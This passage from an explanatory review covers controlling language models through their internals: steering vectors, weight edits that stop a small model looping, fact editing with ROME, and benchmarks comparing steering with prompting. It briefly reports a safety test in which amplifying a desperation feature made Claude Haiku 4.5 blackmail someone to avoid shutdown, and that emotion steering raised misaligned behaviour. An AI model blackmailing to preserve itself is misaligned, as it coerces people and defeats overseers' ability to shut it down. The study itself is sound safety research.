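Sofroniew and colleagues steered along the directions for these concepts to test whether they influence what the model does. Steering changed both the model's preferences and how often it behaved in misaligned ways. This has some bearing on Segerie's question of whether steering a deceptive model towards joy would just produce a joyful deceptive model, since it shows that emotional tone and conduct are not independent, at least in Sonnet 4.5. Developers who train a model to sound more cheerful might unintentionally change its conduct, and they might find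 it useful to monitor emotion concepts for early signs of trouble.

The experiment does not establish these possibilities. It shows that steering along these directions changes Sonnet 4.5's behavior, but not that emotion concepts explain the model's misconduct without steering, or that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* treats the result as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

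### Stopping a small model from looping

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked one AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to make another, the small open-weight Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra could inspect and rewrite the weights but could not train the model. Its final edit changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

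The original score was so low because the model rarely finished its answers. It would repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, it hit its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93 per cent of answers before the edit and 33 per cent after. The model loops on other tasks too, so the edit also raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21 to 62 per cent.

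Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles. It ran them through Qwen and took the difference of means between the looping and the productive texts, which gave a loop direction u of unit length. This took about 15 minutes. Astra spent another eight hours deciding which weights to change and by how much, testing each attempt on practice problems. Removing u from the output of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy on these problems from about 9 to 33 per cent. Removing a random direction instead gave 12.5 per cent, so the choice of direction mattered.

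Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that advanced models can "natively" read and write neural network weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected the next day that this wording conflated separate experiments. Astra had read the raw weights of some tiny networks and identified what the networks did, but to repair Qwen it wrote Python programs and ran the model, much as a human researcher would.

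### Why the weight edit is a form of steering

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, went further and showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering whose strength depends on context. The equivalence follows from the last step of an MLP. Each neuron has a strength n, which depends on the current text, and a fixed vector w, which is one column of a weight matrix. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's strength and adds the total to the residual stream:

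output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

In each of the two layers, Astra picked the 64 neurons that wrote most along u in looping text and changed their vectors:

w → w − 6(u·w)u

Subtracting the component along u once would remove it. Subtracting it six times reverses it, so a neuron that used to write 1 unit along u now writes −5. Nothing at right angles to u changes. Putting the new vectors into the sum gives

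new output = old output − 6s·u

where s is the total amount that the 64 neurons would have written along u without the edit. Someone could therefore leave the weights alone, compute s at every token while the model runs, and subtract 6s·u from the residual stream. The layer's output would be identical.

In ordinary steering, h → h + a·v, the strength a is the same at every token. Here the strength is −6s, and its size grows in proportion to the activity of the chosen neurons. With just two such neurons, whose u·w values are 0.2 and 0.1, activations of 3 and 2 in a looping passage give an s of 0.8, and the edit pushes 4.8 units away from looping. Activations of 0.1 and 0 in a productive passage give an s of 0.02 and a push of only 0.12. Like capping, the edit acts mainly when the model is in the unwanted state. But capping stops at a threshold, while Astra's edit overshoots, so activity that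 used to reinforce a loop now works against it.

Barry also used the equivalence to improve on Astra's method, after noticing that choosing the strengths was a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The push must be large on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, and the solution should change as few neurons as possible. Solving this took minutes instead of hours. Barry's edit used Astra's direction but changed about 16,000 weights instead of about 130,000. It scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same test. Wang and colleagues improved on this further by training the part that determines how hard to push.

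Astra's own contribution was mostly the set of examples. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry's comparison supports the same conclusion for mathematics, though less strongly, since a direction made from the model's own answers scored 47.8 per cent.

Other researchers have stopped loops by intervening elsewhere. Gradient descent found the edit in *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), whose core of four columns amounts to a constant steering vector stored in the weights. In *Keel* (2026), another frontier model repaired a small vision-language model by removing a loop direction from the outputs of its attention blocks across layers 8 to 22, without changing the MLPs. So the success of Astra's edit doesn't mean that looping comes from layers 15 and 19.

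### Released ability and added ability

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, tested whether the edit that raised Qwen's score from 8 to 48 per cent had added mathematical ability or released ability the model already had. When they repeated the experiment, the edit raised MATH-500 accuracy from 7.6 to 51.7 per cent. They then left the weights unchanged and switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose to 48.6 per cent, which is 93 per cent of the gain from the edit.

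They also gave the unedited model 32 more attempts at the 426 problems on which it had looped in all four attempts, using eight simple changes to how it generates text, such as more randomness or a forced end to its reasoning. The problems it solved this way accounted for 97.7 per cent of the edited model's correct answers on the set. The unedited model was therefore already able to solve almost all the problems that the edited model got right.

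A single answer from the edited model was still right more often than one from the best alternative, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the test. On MATH-500 and the easier problems of GSM8K, that advantage disappeared when the unedited model, with thinking off, took a majority vote over several answers using no more tokens in total. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the edited model stayed ahead, and switching off thinking recovered only 56 per cent of the gain.

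Takehi and colleagues had similarly concluded that an edit can clear away whatever keeps a model from using a skill it has, but cannot give it a new one. In their test on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, Astra's edits hardly improved the model's mathematics.

Hennara and colleagues tested this limit with harder tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5 to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which accepts images as well as text. One edit reduced the error rate for individual characters in English documents from 0.67 to 0.36, mainly by steering the model away from starting its answer in the wrong format. On English handwriting, word errors fell by about 40 per cent while character errors barely changed, because the edit had taught the model to put a space before each punctuation mark, as the reference texts do. Arabic handwriting was a better test of ability because the model reads it poorly. One edit reduced errors there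 by 20 per cent, but it did so by making the model more consistent in writing text it could already partly read. No edit corrected the misreading, although ordinary training on similar data does teach small models to read Arabic.

The same experiments show that an intervention can make a model less accurate when it targets a stand-in for ability. On visual mathematics problems, the harness cut off replies at 256 tokens, and about two thirds of the model's replies exceeded this limit. Claude built an edit that made the model more concise. The edit raised the model's estimated score on practice problems, but accuracy on unseen and harder problems fell from 24.8 to 17.1 per cent because the shorter replies left out reasoning that the model needed.

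### Contrasts, mechanisms and what has resisted

Most of these interventions began by contrasting examples. Li and colleagues compared true answers with false ones, Lu and colleagues compared the assistant with other characters, and Astra compared looping text with productive text. The examples for emotion concepts were stories. The weight-arithmetic method applies the same logic to two fine-tuned models instead of two sets of texts.

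A contrast can work with very little data. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction for a reasoning model's self-doubt, its habit of stopping to question its own steps. The direction was made from eight points in a single solution to a school-level problem, yet it reduced expressions of doubt from 88.4 to 6.2 per cent at 14 test points in much harder competition problems. Eight points in one solution seem too few to amount to a theory of self-doubt.

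The loop edit comes closest to resting on a mechanism, because Astra chose neurons by what they write and the algebra explains exactly how the changed weights produce the push. It doesn't explain why Qwen falls into loops in the first place. *A Bias in Disguise* cites an account that attributes looping to errors in learning, but Astra's edit neither used nor tested that account. The Assistant Axis has a different kind of support, since a model's position on it helps predict harmful answers on the next turn. The best example of an intervention designed around a traced computation is still the one in which Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, though that was a demonstration and there was no fault to repair.

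A direction found from contrasts may not represent the concept it is named after, even if it works. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt built these vectors to have this property, so they don't show that the Assistant Axis or the loop direction behaves in the same way. But they show that a direction's effect at one strength can be a poor guide to its effect at another, which matters for methods like Astra's, in which the strength changes from token to token.

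Successful interventions have mostly selected among things a model can already do. Alpaca could already produce the true answer, Llama could play the assistant, and Qwen could finish its reasoning. Interventions have repeatedly failed to add missing skills, such as mathematics in Gemma and Arabic handwriting in Qwen. Removing knowledge has also proved difficult. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

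Deception that nobody has yet observed is a harder target again, because researchers cannot write contrasting examples of it as Astra did for loops.

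## Does finding where something is represented show how to change it?

The case for controlling models through their internals usually depends on the inference that if researchers have found where a model represents something, they can change it there. Factual knowledge is a good test of this inference because researchers can easily check, for example, whether a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

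### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They run the model three times. The first run is normal, and they record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about and will probably answer wrongly. The third run repeats the second but restores one recorded activation, at one token and one layer. The activation's indirect effect is the probability that this brings back:

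indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs had a much larger peak effect than attention, 6.6 points compared with 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

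They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, stands for the subject, and the product Wk is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers average the key for "Space Needle" over several contexts, which gives k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix so that k\* retrieves v\*:

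Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Because uᵀk\* equals 1, Ŵk\* is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output in proportion to uᵀk. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and dividing by it keeps uᵀk small for those keys, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the right one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the facts just as reliably but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field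 to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Does the location of a fact predict where to edit it?

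That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for each fact separately, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly. ROME and its successor, MEMIT, usually edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, each fact should be easiest to rewrite in the layers where tracing places it.

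The researchers edited each fact at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

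ROME's high success rate accounts for part of this. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so a fact's location could make little difference. But the pattern also held for other measures of success and for editing methods whose results varied more. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation in results. It helped most when the aim was to make the model answer correctly from the same noisy prompt that tracing uses, a task with little practical value.

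Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the unedited model, not where an edit would best change the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others have written. Tracing still helped find the right token, but not which layer to edit for a particular fact. The experiments covered short English prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

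Causal tracing may also put facts in the wrong place. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) avoids this problem by planting invented facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights or in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning. The locating method was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98. But when the researchers tried to make the model forget the facts, changing the LoRA worked better in 35 of 36 cases, regardless of where the fact was stored. The fact's location matched the better place to intervene in only 17 of the 36 cases, about what would be expected by chance.

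Locating a fact in a model is also harder than finding an entry in a lookup table. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can see how the model recalls it without finding a single place to change it.

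In other cases, location has been a good guide. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off the attention heads behind a capability can remove it selectively. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) describe a medical image model that misclassified a skin lesion when the word "regular" was overlaid on the image. Suppressing the component that contributed most to the error, which responds to text, restored the right diagnosis. In both cases, finding the components responsible showed what to switch off, but writing a new fact also requires a suitable value and a place from which it will reach the output.

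Results from training are more mixed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes fine-tuning AI agents on an overseer's corrections, either in the usual way or only in the layers that localisation had linked to the agents' failures. In Qwen, fine-tuning only those layers did better in all three runs and reduced the burden on the overseer by 84 to 86 per cent. It failed in other model families, for reasons that differed between models.

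### The gap between prediction and control

The same problem arises with directions. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it. One possible cause is that probes can pick up accidental correlations. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest another that would apply even if a probe had found a real representation of the concept.

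Suppose one layer copies information about the previous token into the current one, and stores it in a different direction to keep the two apart. If t is the current token's vector, p is the previous token's vector and A is the matrix that turns p to its new direction, the layer produces

t′ = t + Ap

A model might represent toxicity along two directions. In a two-dimensional example, (1, 0) could mean "this word is toxic" and (0, 1) "the previous word was toxic". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echoes. If researchers train a probe on the last word of each prompt, and that word is usually a harmless one like "the", the probe will learn the direction (0, 1). It may predict toxic continuations very well. But if the model relies mainly on (1, 0) to choose the next word, removing (0, 1) will do little to reduce toxicity. The best intervention would probably subtract a different amount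 of each direction, and researchers would have to find those amounts by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, though they think the design of transformers makes it plausible.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured the gap between finding a representation and being able to change it. They tried to make four models mention topics such as coffee, yoga or New York while completing 210 open-ended prompts. They compared probes, SAE features and steering vectors with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate activation to show which words that activation already makes likely. To use the lens for control, they ran that step in reverse, turning a word into a direction in activation space.

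The probes detected every topic with 100 per cent accuracy, on both training data and new examples. But steering with them took much larger changes to the activations than steering with the logit lens, and the text deteriorated more. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had often learned accidental patterns. They also found that many SAE features had inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee might respond to beans instead. The test favoured the logit lens, because success meant producing a particular word and the lens steers with that word's own output vector. The lens could not be used to make a model write in French. Asking for a topic in the prompt worked better than every internal method.

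Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which successful edits moved the activations. SAE edits were almost at right angles to logit-lens edits, even when both made the model bring up the same topic. So there can be several ways to produce a behaviour, and finding one direction that works doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAEs and probes mostly capture the model's input, while the lenses capture what it is about to output.

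*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) chooses features by distinguishing input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In Gemma 2, few features did both strongly. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones. Moderately amplifying a feature that responded to "primary" did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

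To find output features, Arad and colleagues score each feature by amplifying it once on a neutral prompt and checking whether the expected words become more likely. Steering with only the highest-scoring features about doubled how often the text contained the target words, which helps explain why SAEs had looked so poor at steering. But the score comes from a small steering experiment, so the improvement shows the value of testing a feature's effect, not of knowing where it is active.

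The gap also appears in longer outputs. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that features that detect a behaviour in a model's final answer predict it poorly early in the model's reasoning and better as the answer approaches. Most steering vectors come from finished responses, so they may represent what the behaviour looks like rather than what leads to it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models and found that the directions that change what a model says about its appetite for risk are largely separate from those that change how much risk it takes. Steering with a direction found through a questionnaire could therefore make a model describe itself as cautious without making it act cautiously.

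Evidence also suggests that being able to read an answer inside a model is a fair sign that steering will work, though not a requirement. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites Billa's study of five models, in which the accuracy of the logit lens predicted how well steering would work, with correlations between models of 0.86 to 0.91. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for exceptions by testing six models on 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals or naming capitals. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer. In three, the lens revealed the answer but steering failed. In the other 59, both methods worked or both failed.

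### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's researchers have tried to narrow the gap between finding a representation and knowing how to change it by looking at what a feature influences as well as what activates it. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, begins with a model answering the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features in the middle layers activate on the same token of the prompt. Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. Inhibiting one leaves the answer unchanged, while inhibiting the other changes it from "Green" to "Red".

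The two features connect to different later features. The first connects to features for writing web colour codes, such as #6dbe5b. The second connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model output "green". Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together, so that the ranking would reflect ordinary text.

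If the first feature concerns colour codes, inhibiting it should affect the model's answer when someone asks for one. The researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and inhibited the first feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. The account of the feature correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in a new case, a test that few steering studies attempt. It can be misleading to ask whether a feature controls "green" in general, since the first feature affected the answer about the colour code but not the one about grass.

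Goel and colleagues then tested whether such information helps more widely. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group from most to least likely to have an effect, and converted the position of the right feature to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

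A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four features to choose from, guessing would put the right one at position 2.5 on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to position 2.4, and 0.355 to position 2.1. The usual ways of describing a feature were barely better than guessing at telling which of several similar features mattered, and the connections helped only moderately. With 10 groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The result also depends on how well Opus used the information, so a better method might get more out of the same connections.

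The researchers applied the same idea to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail, but amplifying any of the others did not. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. It also builds on the earlier finding that steering emotion concepts changes a model's behaviour, because it suggests which of several similar representations to monitor. However, the researchers showed this for only one feature in one scenario.

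### Hewitt's tests of linearity

Even a well-chosen direction is hard to use if pushing harder along it produces a different kind of effect. Most steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Hewitt takes two more precise claims from a statement by Chris Olah. One is that the further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more intense the feature is. The other is that adding two features' directions represents both features together. If these claims held, doubling a push towards formality would make the text more formal, and adding a push towards politeness would make it polite as well.

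Hewitt used gradient descent to build counterexamples to both claims in ordinary language models. His vector with four effects contradicts the first claim. At one strength it steers the model towards negative sentiment, at the other three it steers towards different tasks, and each strength affects only its own task. The pair of vectors contradicts the second claim because their sum steers the model towards an unrelated task. Testing each vector alone would not reveal this effect.

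One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt optimised them to behave strangely, and a network with thousands of dimensions may contain many strange directions that no ordinary text would ever activate. A difference of means at least comes from the model's own activations on real text. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in such a space is odd too, and that he sees no reason to consider it, or an SAE feature, more natural. He adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and do less damage to the text, so developers have reason to use them. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it so that it excludes his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

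Other work supports part of his reply. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different vectors can change behaviour in practically the same way, so a vector's effect cannot identify it as the model's own representation. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features. If the vectors encoded the concepts, the matching features should have been prominent, but they appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The low rate could also mean that the SAE features were mislabelled. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the more familiar problem that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another, which is hard to explain if each concept has one direction that works everywhere.

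Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear, but his experiments show that linearity is not a general law of these networks. It may be a good approximation for a particular direction over a particular range of strengths, but researchers have to check each case. The objection about naturalness would be stronger if someone showed, for example, that the effects of vectors stay predictable as long as activations remain within the range that ordinary text produces.

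### Building models around labelled concepts

Some developers try to avoid this problem by designing models whose concepts have known effects. Guide Labs, an American company, has built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Every prediction passes through a component called a concept module, which represents the text as a set of concepts that people can understand. The score of each possible next word is a linear function of how active these concepts are, so anyone can see how much a concept contributes to a word's score, and removing the concept removes exactly that contribution.

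In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that researchers use SAEs and probes to look for controllable concepts in models that may never have had them. The model Steerling doesn't require this search. Given a prompt that began "Things to know before you start", it normally wrote instructions for installing a computer game, but users can direct it to another subject by activating a concept such as tenancy law. They can also suppress that concept when a prompt is about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

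Nguyen tested 100 concepts in Steerling on 20 prompts each and had another language model score the outputs. Activating a concept raised the average score for expressing it from 0.015 to 0.783, while the text kept 84 per cent of its original quality score. This evidence comes from Steerling's developer, and the test did not compare Steerling with prompting or with steering an ordinary model. The concepts were topics, which are among the easiest things to steer. Steerling is also a base model without chat training, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave.

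One objection from the research on facts and features does not apply to this design, because the connection between a concept and the next word is explicit. But a large neural network still determines which concepts are active. When the model writes a longer text, it also feeds each word it chooses back into that network, so suppressing tenancy law at one step may not stop the model from reaching the same advice through concepts such as contracts or courts. A tendency to deceive would be easy to find only if the module had an accurately labeled concept for it.

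### What would settle the question

In a decisive test, researchers would study a behaviour and then, before trying any intervention, state which part of the model to change, by how much, and what else would change as a result. Others would carry out the intervention on new prompts. To show that finding the location helps, the researchers' choices would have to work better than two easy alternatives. One is to change the same layer every time, which worked for Hase and colleagues. The other is to try a weak version of each intervention and see what happens.

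*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that knowing where a model represents something adds little to predictions of whether an intervention will work. The model's response to a weak trial intervention was by far the best predictor. Trials also helped to choose interventions that did less damage to neighbouring facts. Hewitt's vector with four effects shows how such a trial could mislead, but the predictions were fairly good across three models (AUROC 0.80 to 0.83).

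*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a measure of internal structure predicted how readily features would steer refusal slightly better than a single weak trial did. Across 89 SAE features, the correlation was −0.435 for the structural measure, which captures how closely other features crowd around a feature, and −0.339 for the weak trial. If this held for many behaviours and in models the researchers had not studied before, it would be good evidence that internal structure can show how to change a model. If weak trials usually predicted better, localisation would still help to narrow down the candidates, but researchers would have to find the right intervention by trying it.

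Off-target effects would make the comparison more important. A short trial can show whether an intervention has the intended effect, but it is unlikely to reveal harm that occurs on one prompt in ten thousand. Knowing the model's structure would be most valuable if it let us predict that harm, and *Look Before You Steer* leaves this to future work.

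## Do internal interventions beat prompting and fine-tuning?

A weak trial can help researchers choose between two interventions, but a developer usually has easier options than either. The simplest is to prompt the model for the behaviour. Prompting worked best in the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, who deliberately chose easy settings. Several benchmarks now make the comparison on harder tasks. Most compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that comparisons with fine-tuning are still scarce.

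### How AxBench scores steering

Many of the later comparisons build on *AxBench* (2025), which tests methods on 500 concepts at a time in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The concepts come from automatically written labels for SAE features in those models. A concept can be a subject, such as terms related to apple trees, or a rule, such as including a telephone number. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer. For each concept, the methods can learn from 144 example answers, half of them with the concept.

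Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it addresses the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer that gets 2 for fluency, 2 for expressing the concept and 1 for relevance to the question scores 1.5 overall. If the concept is apple trees, an answer that talks only about them and ignores the question gets 0, the same as an answer that never mentions them.

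The prompting baseline adds a sentence before the user's instruction. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the user asks how to make a cake, and the added sentence is an instruction to refer to programming constructs and data structures even if they have nothing to do with the question.

Prompting and fine-tuning far outperformed methods that change activations. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines, although the concepts came from the SAEs' own feature labels. This may be partly because few features both respond to a concept and promote it, as Arad and colleagues found. The best internal method, the new ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it, and it closed part of the gap with prompting and fine-tuning.

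The test suits prompting because a person can ask for every target in a sentence. We can learn little from it about tendencies that nobody can describe, or that a model would hide if asked. But much of the enthusiasm for steering came from demonstrations with targets that are easy to describe, such as weddings and the Golden Gate Bridge, and prompting usually did better on such targets.

### Training the direction

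Potts, who has defended interpretability against its critics, co-wrote *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) with Wu, Yu and others. They suspected that the problem was how researchers had trained the vectors. In AxBench, researchers had trained them to imitate answers that contained the concept. In the final stages of training a chat model, developers instead show it which of two answers people prefer. An earlier method, BiPO, had trained steering vectors on such preferences, but it also kept the steered model close to the original, which Wu and colleagues thought would work against strong steering. A model hardly ever mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers a programming question, so a vector that makes it do so has to move the model far from its usual behavior.

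Their method, RePS, drops that restriction. Take an instruction with an ordinary answer y and another answer y_c that contains the concept. With the vector added, training tries to increase

Δ₊ = (β/|y_c|) · log p(y_c) − (1/|y|) · log p(y)

Here p is the probability that the steered model gives to an answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length stops the method from favouring short answers. The weight β depends on how unlikely the unsteered model finds the concept:

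β = max(log p₀(y) − log p₀(y_c), 1)

If the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −40 and the other answer −100, β is 60, so training puts a large weight on the unlikely answer. If the model gives both answers the same log-probability, β is 1.

RePS also trains the same vector to suppress the concept. For this, the preferred answer is the ordinary one, and the intervention is a one-sided version of directional ablation. With v scaled to unit length, it is

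h → h − max(h·v, 0)v

An activation's component along v drops to 0 if it is 3 but doesn't change if it is −2. Ordinary ablation would have raised the −2 to 0, adding some of the concept to a text that had none.

Wu and colleagues tested the RePS training objective on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used it to train a single vector, a LoRA and a LoReFT, which makes small learned changes to the activations. RePS beat the earlier objectives at every model size and came much closer to matching prompting, but prompting still worked better.

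The single vector that RePS trains and the difference of means have almost the same effect on the residual stream. Both add a multiple of a fixed direction, and they differ mainly in how researchers find it. Such a vector can carry a lot of information, even in GPT-2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which gradient descent found vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. The weak results of simple steering therefore don't show that adding a vector is a poor way to control a model. Hewitt draws the same distinction between an intervention and the method of finding it in the title of another paper, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, and cites that paper and RePS in support of trained vectors.

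This progress does little to support the claim that understanding brings control. The more a direction comes from training on the desired output, the more the method resembles fine-tuning with very few parameters, and the less it depends on knowing how the model represents the concept. A trained vector is still easier to inspect than a million changed weights, and someone can weaken or remove it, which Wu and colleagues count as a reason to prefer it.

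### Counting the side effects

By 2026 some internal methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score, but the only side effects that score covers are irrelevant or badly written answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a benchmark that compares 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Besides concept expression, relevance and fluency, it measures general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, resistance to jailbreaks, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness.

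For each of eleven measures, SteerScope subtracts the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. It divides this loss by the measure's range, so that all measures count equally, and averages the results. For example, a loss of 0.5 points in relevance, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.25.

A-PSR, which its designers built to mimic prompting, expressed concepts most strongly. It applies learned directions at every layer and adjusts their strength at each token based on the activation there. In the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the eleven measures. No activation method in either model expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without a larger average loss.

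The table shows part of the comparison on the 2B model, using 50 concepts and English instructions. The first three columns are in points on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows how much of its gain in overall score each method kept, on average, when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
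|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

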